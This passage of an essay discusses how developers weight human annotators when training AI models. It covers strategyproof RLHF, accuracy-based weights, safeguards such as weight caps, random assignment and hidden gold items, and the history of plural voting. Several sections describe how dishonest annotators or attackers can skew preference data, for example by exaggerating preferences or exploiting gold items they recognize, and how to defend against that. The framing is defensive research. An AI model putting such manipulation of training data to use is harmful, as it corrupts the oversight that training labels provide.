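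In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, tightening these limits made the scores less accurate when most users were trustworthy, because honest ratings couldn't move the scores as far. Tournesol has nevertheless used Solidago since September 2023, and by the time of the paper more than 10,000 active users had compared over 35,000 videos. The paper doesn't report how well the system has resisted real attacks.

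In Solidago, trust is mainly evidence that an account belongs to one real person. A who.int email address doesn't show that its owner is good at judging videos. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version that also asked contributors for their degrees and areas of expertise. A site could use such information to give experts more voting rights, but it would have to verify the degrees, since anyone can claim one. Voting rights in Solidago depend on trust and on whether a rating is public, not on expertise.

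### Rewards for honest reports

Identity checks don't stop real people from giving dishonest answers to get the result they want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Standard training isn't strategyproof, because annotators can gain by exaggerating their preferences, as an earlier section explained.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that one strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. In their example, one annotator disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, really cares about. The method treats the exaggeration as real and chooses a model that suits her.

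Full protection can also make the resulting model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always select one fixed voter's choice or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can fail to select what nearly everyone wants.

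They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature, such as brevity, and takes the median. Suppose five annotators value brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last one claims 100 instead, the average rises from 4 to 22, but the median stays at 3. The method is also cautious where the data leave annotators' values uncertain. With enough annotators and comparisons, its result approaches the best model.

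The guarantee holds only if annotators' preferences are weighted sums of known features and the developer can adjust each feature independently. The second condition would fail if, say, more accurate answers were always longer. The method doesn't require learning the truth later, because it treats every annotator's preferences as legitimate. For the same reason, it can't give more weight to annotators who are right more often. A developer could use a weighted median instead, but then anyone with more than half the weight would decide the result alone.

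Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, do reward accuracy. In each round, annotators state the probability that one output is better than another. The developer combines their reports, trains the model, releases it and learns from customers which output really was better. She then updates each annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

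The error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and α controls how fast the weights change.

When weights depend on squared error, an annotator who wants to keep her weight does best to report what she believes. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that the first output is better. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100%, it is 0.30. With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12, so an honest annotator would end up with about three times the weight of one who had the same beliefs but always rounded them to 0% or 100%.

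Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the combined reports become about as accurate on average as the best single annotator's. They tested this only in simulations with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

Their result depends on the developer learning the correct answer to every comparison after each round. This is plausible for forecasts that can soon be checked, but not for advice whose effects take years to appear. If the developer treats customer ratings as the correct answers, an attacker can try to manipulate the ratings instead. If she uses the panel's own consensus, she recreates the problem with the Community Notes filter.

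The result also assumes that annotators want influence for its own sake. An annotator who cares about one particular answer could report honestly for 99 rounds and lie in the last, when she no longer needs to preserve her weight.

The two papers reach different conclusions about the median. Hao and Duan prove that it isn't truthful in their setting, because annotators who want the system to pick their report will try to guess what the others will say. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about how the final model behaves and therefore gain little by misreporting to a median. A developer therefore has to consider what her annotators want before she can tell which rule will keep them honest.

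### Safeguards and their costs

Developers who use these methods still need ordinary precautions. A simple one is to cap each judge's weight. If the developer of the five-judge panel limits the expert to three times the weight of an ordinary judge, the expert needs at least one other judge's agreement to win, and the panel's accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.0%. The cap does not make the panel safe, because if an attacker corrupts the expert, the panel is still right only 13% of the time, compared with never without the cap.

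Capping each judge's weight encourages an attacker to use more judges, so developers need to check people's identities. They should also cap the combined weight of AI judges from the same company, because one bad update could affect them all.

Caps work better if judges can't choose their items. Suppose an attacker controls five of 100 annotators, and three annotators vote on each item. If annotators choose their own items, the attacker can put two of the five on any item and decide the result. If the developer assigns items at random, two or more of the five will be among the three voters on only 0.6% of items. But if each of the five has triple weight and everyone else has a weight of 1, any one of them can outvote two others, and they control 14% of items. Random assignment prevents the developer from sending every item to the person best qualified to judge it, but she can keep some of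 that benefit by assigning items at random among several qualified people.

Gold items should be hidden among ordinary ones and replaced regularly, because an attacker who recognizes them can answer them perfectly and lie on everything else. Comparing scores on old and new gold items can reveal whether someone recognizes the old ones. A judge who gets 48 of 50 old items right but only 38 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the old answers.

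Replacing 50 gold items a week takes 650 hours of expert time a year if each item takes 15 minutes to write and check. When a system uses outcomes instead of gold items, it should count only answers that judges gave before they could see the outcome. Community Notes does this when it calculates a rater's score. Later ratings still affect the note, but nobody can earn a reputation by agreeing with a result that is already public.

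The people who write the gold answers should not also set the weights or supply the judges. Otherwise one person can decide who counts as competent, much as a government that sets voting qualifications can choose its own voters. At least two people should answer each gold item separately, so that an attacker must corrupt both to insert a false answer. This roughly doubles the cost of the gold answers. Small teams may not have enough staff to separate the roles, but they could ask an outside organization to hold part of the test.

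Audits help catch what these precautions miss. A developer can leave out each judge, or each group of related judges, in turn and count how many combined verdicts change. If removing one judge changes many verdicts, specialists should check a sample of those that changed. On the panel of five, weighting should reverse about 21% of majority verdicts and be right in 77% of those cases. If it is right much less often, the expert is less reliable than her weight implies, whether or not anyone has corrupted her.

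Outsiders can audit a system only if they can see how it works. X publishes the Community Notes code and data for this purpose, which made the studies by Truong, Nudo, Selvam and their colleagues possible. But attackers can study the same material. X delays the release of its ratings by 48 hours, which makes it harder to follow the scores in real time. Tournesol lets people rate privately if they fear retaliation, but gives private ratings half weight because outsiders can't check them.

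Finally, judges whose weight is reduced should be able to appeal. An honest annotator may have lost points because a gold answer was wrong, and her complaint could be the first sign that someone has tampered with the test. Appeals take time, and explaining a score can reveal which items were gold. Instead of explaining the score right away, the developer can have someone who didn't write the test review the disputed answers, and publish the gold items after retiring them.

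## Decide who may set the weights: the record of plural voting

Audits, appeals and hidden gold items make weights harder to corrupt, but someone still has to choose the weights and the test of competence behind them. Governments in Belgium and Britain faced the same choice when they used plural voting, which gives some citizens more votes than others, in national elections. Some defenders of plural voting wanted a mild form of epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. But neither country tested what voters knew, and much of the extra voting power went to people with property.

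### Mill's case for unequal votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for plural voting in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He began by arguing that nearly everyone should have a vote. He thought that having a vote helped to educate people. A laborer who repeats one task all day learns from political discussion how distant events affect him, but he is left out of that discussion if nobody needs his vote. Mill also thought it unjust to tax a man, send him to war and demand his obedience without counting his opinion. And he expected even well-meaning rulers to neglect people without votes, because they would be busy with the people they had to answer to.

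Mill did allow exceptions, and would have excluded people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, people who paid no tax, and anyone who had recently lived on poor relief. He would have liked to test history and geography too, but most people had no chance to learn them and nobody had a trustworthy way to examine voters. He thought an attempt would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". His own test was deliberately crude. The applicant would copy a sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar, which left little room for favoritism.

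Mill thought everyone should have a vote, but not an equal one. When two people disagree about business they share, one of them has to give way, and he thought it should be the one with the worse judgment. He did not apply this argument to matters that concern only one person, who may follow his own opinion however much wiser someone else is. By this reasoning, the man with prostate cancer in the earlier example decides for himself how much risk to take.

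National affairs concern everyone, and most voters would be manual laborers. Mill feared that they would choose badly and that they would pass laws to benefit their own class. He thought extra votes for the educated would counter both dangers. He didn't think this insulted anyone, because having a smaller say is very different from having none.

Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought it possible to compare groups roughly. Ideally the state would examine people's education directly. Until it could, he proposed to go by occupation:

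- Employers, foremen and skilled workers would rank above ordinary laborers, and bankers, merchants and manufacturers above shopkeepers. People would have to do the job successfully for some time, perhaps three years, so that nobody could take it up just for the votes.
- Members of the professions and university graduates would qualify, as would people who passed examinations such as the ones Oxford and Cambridge had opened to outsiders.

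Mill rejected property as a test for extra votes. He accepted that rich people were better educated on average, but he thought wealth depended too much on luck, and a poor man who educated himself could not count on becoming rich. He also thought that tying votes to money would discredit plural voting. Still, he would have kept the existing rule that let some property owners vote in several constituencies until someone found a better test. Even without a property test, his list of occupations would have favored the better-off, since bankers and employers were richer than laborers.

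Mill added two safeguards. Anyone, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. The people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else together. He wanted the educated to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

The second safeguard is easy to put into numbers. If a share s of voters have w votes each and everyone else has one, the limit is

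w × s < 1 − s

If 10% of voters are privileged, each can have up to eight votes. If 35% are, even two votes each is too many.

Mill defended plural voting on principle as well as for the better decisions he expected from it. He thought equal voting was wrong because citizens learn from it that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge, and he said he would still favor plural voting even if equal votes turned out as well as anyone could hope. That part of his argument is hard to test, since no election result could count against it.

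### Belgium's second and third votes

Until 1893, only Belgian men who paid enough direct tax could vote, about 2% of the population. That April, parliament blocked proposals for a wider franchise and the Belgian Labor Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work, and security forces killed at least 13. Within a week parliament agreed to a compromise that gave every man aged 25 or over at least one vote and some men two or three. *A Labor Victory*, a Marlborough Express news report from that week, describes labor leaders accepting this as an "instalment" and promising to keep fighting plural voting.

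The Belgian Senate's *Suffrage universel pur et simple* (2019), a history for the centenary of equal male suffrage, puts the new electorate at more than 21% of the population. It says the extra votes were meant to dilute the working class's influence, and that liberal and Catholic politicians had been reluctant to let workers vote at all.

*L'avènement du suffrage universel masculin il y a un siècle* (Bouhon, 2021) sets out who qualified for extra votes in elections to the lower house. Nobody could have more than three votes in total.

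| Qualification | Extra votes |
|---|---|
| Aged 35 or over, married or a widower with legitimate children, and paying at least 5 francs of tax on his home | 1 |
| Aged 25 or over and owning real estate worth at least 2,000 francs, or government bonds or savings that paid at least 100 francs a year | 1 |
| Aged 25 or over with a higher-education diploma or a full secondary-school certificate, or in a post or profession that implied the same education | 2 |

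Supporters defended all of this as a test of competence. *On Behalf of Children?* (de Briey, Héraut and Ottaviani, 2009) reports that supporters saw voting as a public function that required ability. They thought owning property showed that a man could manage his affairs, and heading a family showed that he was used to considering other people's interests. The extra vote for the head of a family was not meant to represent his wife and children.

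De Briey and colleagues report that, of Belgium's 1.4 million or so voters, around 20% had two votes and 15% had three. Every 100 voters therefore had 65 + 40 + 45 = 150 votes, and the 35 men with extra votes cast 85 of them, or 57%. This exceeded Mill's limit, although the 35 could outvote everyone else only if they agreed with one another, and they often didn't.

The same figures show that most men with extra votes did not get them for their education. A diploma brought two extra votes at once, so the men with exactly two votes, who were more than half of this group, had all qualified through their home or property. Some of the men with three votes had also qualified without a diploma.

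The number of votes a man had also depended on where he lived. In 1899 the socialist leader Émile Vandervelde and his colleagues moved to abolish plural voting, and the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de revision de l'article 47 de la Constitution* contains their case and official counts. Molenbeek, a suburb of Brussels, had 32 extra votes for every 100 voters, and Vilvoorde, a mostly rural district nearby, had 90. Many city workers rented rooms and so didn't pay the tax on a home, while country people were more likely to have a house or some land. Around Charleroi, an industrial area where most married workers had their own homes, most heads of families had at least two votes. Political competence probably didn't follow housing this closely.

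Vandervelde also accused rural officials of giving their political allies extra votes and denying opponents theirs. He pointed out that crediting a real voter with a vote he hasn't earned is much easier than putting many invented voters on a list. He had an obvious interest in making the charge and gave no count of false votes, so we don't know how common the practice was. But his point about detection is good and applies to any system of weights.

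### What plural voting did to Belgian elections

In the first election under the new rules, in 1894, the Catholic party won 53% of the votes and 68% of the seats. The Senate's history attributes this gap to the majority system rather than to plural voting, because a party with more than half the votes in a district took all its seats. The Liberals suffered most, with 30% of the votes and 13% of the seats. The gap narrowed after Belgium adopted proportional representation in 1899. In 1900, the Catholics won 48% of the votes and 57% of the seats.

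These percentages already include the second and third votes, so they can't show what equal voting would have produced. Vandervelde argued that the Catholics' lead in the elections of 1896 and 1898, a few thousand votes out of more than two million, would have melted away without plural voting. With a lead that small he may well have been right. Nobody could check, because officials put the ballots of men with one, two and three votes into the same boxes. (A developer who stores only weighted totals has the same problem.)

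Vandervelde's more serious complaint was that plural voting produced a parliamentary majority with a vital interest in keeping it. The constitution also made the system hard to change. Parliament had to declare that an article needed revision, hold an election under the existing rules and then find a two-thirds majority, so men with extra votes could use them when the future of plural voting was at stake. Parliament rejected a revision in April 1902, the day after the civic guard shot dead six demonstrators in Leuven. In April 1913, according to the Senate's history, 350,000 workers joined another general strike.

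The First World War led Parliament to end the system in open breach of the constitution. The lawful route required one more election with plural votes. Bouhon reports that Prime Minister Léon Delacroix considered this morally impossible, because it would exclude soldiers under 25 and give extra votes to war profiteers. It would also have been difficult in practice, because many local records had burned, some voters had lost the houses that qualified them, and others had grown rich enough during the war to qualify for the first time. Parliament therefore passed an ordinary law that gave one vote to every man aged 21 or over and to a small number of women, mainly widows and mothers of men killed in the war. The lower house approved it unanimously, and it became law on May 9, 1919.

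At the election that November, the Labor Party went from 40 seats to 70, while the Catholics fell from 99 to 73 and lost their majority. Equal votes don't explain all of this, because the voting age had also dropped by four years, a new way of distributing seats matched them more closely to votes, and the country had been through four years of occupation. Parliament amended the constitution to match in 1921. Most Belgian women did not get the vote in national elections until 1948.

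### Extra constituencies in Britain

Some British local elections gave certain voters several ballots in the same place, as Mill noted. In elections to Parliament, a man could instead vote in every constituency where he qualified, which might include those of his home, his other property and his university. In 1892 the politician George Shaw-Lefevre told the House of Commons that he had five votes, and that he had heard of a clergyman who collected qualifications as a hobby and had voted in at least forty places at one general election. Both totals exceeded Belgium's limit of three votes.

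University votes came close to what Mill wanted, since a graduate had at least completed a course of study. Votes for property and business premises rewarded wealth directly. They could also matter more than the same number of extra votes in Belgium, because an owner with land in a closely fought constituency could vote there. Liberal and Unionist officials agreed that plural votes had won the Unionists 29 seats in December 1910, when the two parties finished almost level. The Liberal government tried to end the practice, but the First World War interrupted its bill. In 1918 Parliament limited each person to two votes, and in 1948 it abolished the university seats and the business vote for parliamentary elections.

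A few forms of plural voting survive. For example, businesses in the City of London, the financial district, still have votes in its local elections, and larger employers have more of them.

Neither country's experience provides much evidence about whether competent voters make better decisions, because the systems counted diplomas, premises and tax payments instead of measuring competence. Both countries do show what happened to the qualifications once political parties had a stake in them.

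### Brennan, Estlund and the right to rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the evidence or without understanding it. Most people would say the state should not enforce the verdict, because the defendant had a right to a competent jury. Brennan argues that elections are similar. Voters impose serious decisions on people who can't opt out, and many voters know little about politics and reason about it badly. They have little reason to do better, because a single vote almost never changes the result.

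Brennan compares political systems by their results and thinks epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, would be justified if it worked better than democracy does in practice. He discusses several versions, including extra votes for people who pass a test, votes only for those who pass, and a council of well-informed citizens that can veto laws but not make them.

David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy", accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what you should eat, but she can't order you to eat it. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and that reasonable people will always dispute who the wise are. Equal voting avoids that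 dispute because it doesn't rank anyone.

Brennan replies that he needs only the weaker claim that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, even if experts have no special right to rule. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks each voter is owed an equal share of power. But someone still has to decide who is incompetent, and Estlund can object that reasonable people will dispute that decision too.

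His other objection, about bias, would apply even if everyone agreed that the competent should rule. Educated people may share a prejudice or a blind spot that does more harm than their education does good. Some of these biases are easy to see. Suppose a town is half homeowners and half renters, and 60% of the homeowners pass a test of political knowledge but only 30% of the renters do. Two-thirds of those who pass are homeowners, so their interests will dominate. The town could correct this by giving two votes to each renter who passes.

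Brennan favors a more elaborate correction of this kind, which he calls government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, takes a short test of basic facts and states their age, income, race and so on. Statisticians then estimate how the same people would have voted if they had all answered the test perfectly. He also argues that people vote mostly for what they think is good for the country, and that uninformed votes may not protect the people who cast them.

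Estlund worries about biases nobody has thought to measure. The renters who pass might mostly be people who expect to buy a house soon. Doubling their votes would then bring the town no closer to the views of lifelong renters, even though the published totals would look balanced. The simulated oracle has the same weakness, because it can adjust only for characteristics in its data. Equal voting doesn't rule out bias either, since a majority can share a prejudice as easily as a minority can. The objection is stronger against confident claims that a particular test will improve decisions than against trying one on a small scale and checking the results.

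In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* (2018), Thomas Mulligan suggests a different way of avoiding the test, which is to calculate each voter's competence without an agreed set of correct answers. If the calculation compares voters' choices with one another, it can penalize a minority for its values, just as weighting annotators by agreement can.

### Experts and the public in AI alignment

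Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, have the same dispute about whose values a model should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took a position close to Estlund's. He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. On this view, a company would not be entitled to impose its answer just because it was right about ethics. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority applies much the same idea to annotators.

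The jury theorem can support trusting either experts or the public, though it is sometimes offered as a reason to prefer the public. If errors are independent, a majority of 11 experts who are each right 80% of the time is right 98.8% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time is right 99.9% of the time. But if the members of the public are each right only 45% of the time, their majority is almost always wrong. Which group a developer should ask therefore depends on how accurate each group is and how far its members share mistakes. On many moral questions, people don't even agree that there is a correct answer.

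In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman try to find wiser answers without choosing the wise people first. Their method, moral graph elicitation, has three steps:

1. A language model interviews each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in such a situation and summarizes the answer as a value.
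2. Participants read about someone who moves from one of these values to another, and say whether that person has become wiser.
3. These judgments form a graph, with arrows that point from each value to any that participants considered wiser. The values with the most support then guide the chatbot.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought such advice, often won, although nobody had labeled these women experts. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won.

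This comes closer than Belgium did to meeting one of Mill's conditions, that people with less influence should be able to understand the reasons for it and see that they are just. Participants give weight to a value in a particular situation, so a person can be influential on one question and not on the next, and there is no credential to buy or inherit. But the organizers keep some control, because they choose the questions and use a language model to conduct the interviews and write the stories. A story about someone moving from one value to another may suggest that the change was an improvement. And if most participants fail to see the wisdom in a minority's value, it will rank low, as it would in an ordinary vote. The satisfaction figures are encouraging about fairness, but they don't show that the winning values were wiser.

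### What carries over to annotators

Some objections to plural voting are much weaker when a developer weights annotators. Annotators are hired to do a job, and giving an expert extra weight on a question of fact gives them no power over the others, so Estlund's fallacy doesn't arise. Annotators' tasks are also narrower. A voter has to judge taxes, schools and foreign policy with one ballot, while an annotator may only have to say whether a stated dose is in the recommended range.

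Developers can also check some of the answers. Mill used occupation as a stand-in for competence because he had no trustworthy examination, and no country can rerun an election to find out which side was right. A developer who has gold items, meaning items with known answers, can measure skill at the actual task. On the earlier panel with one 90% judge and four 60% judges, ideal weights let the expert outvote everyone else together, which breaks Mill's limit. For a checkable fact, the developer can justify this by the gain of 11 percentage points in accuracy over equal weights. If the five were deciding what counts as an acceptable joke, the same weights would let one person decide without that justification.

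Yet developers still use proxies similar to Belgium's. The specialist pools described in the first section required a degree or work experience, which are easy to verify and usually some evidence of skill. But acquiring them takes money and time, so requiring them can exclude capable people who had less of both. Mill's remedy was to let anyone take the examination. A developer can do the same by opening its gold test to applicants without the credential, though it would have to grade more tests. Proxies can also go out of date, as Belgium's did when the war made new fortunes and destroyed old houses.

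Vandervelde's remark about false votes applies to annotator weights with little change. An auditor who counts annotators will notice fifty invented ones, but may not notice that someone has raised fifty real annotators' weights from 1 to 2. Even if each judge's influence is capped, the auditor needs a record of every change in weight and the reason for it.

The rule for changing the weights needs the most care. Belgium abolished plural voting only by ignoring a procedure that would have let plural voters decide whether to keep it. A developer would recreate that problem if its most heavily weighted judges wrote the next gold answers or approved the next weights. It could instead give these tasks to people whose influence doesn't depend on the result. It could also make weights expire after a fixed time unless fresh evidence supports them. Expiry will sometimes discard good weights, and retesting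 judges costs money.

Annotation is worse than the Belgian system in one respect, because most people affected by a chatbot have no vote on its training labels and may not know that any vote took place. A Belgian laborer with a single vote could at least use it, join a party and go on strike. Mill's warning about neglect applies to the people without a vote, since even a well-meaning company will attend first to the people it must answer to. Equal weights for annotators would not help, because most of the people affected are not annotators.

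Belgium's figures suggest that who gets a vote can matter more than how votes are weighted. The reform of 1893 raised the share of votes held by men with a single vote from almost zero to 43%, and the reform of 1919 would have raised the same men's share from 43% to 65%. Getting the vote at all therefore increased their share about twice as much as making votes equal. Almost all women, who were about half the adult population, had no vote under either rule. A company that wants the public to have a real say in a chatbot's values should therefore settle who takes part before it adjusts anyone's weight, and let those people decide whether to have unequal weights at all.
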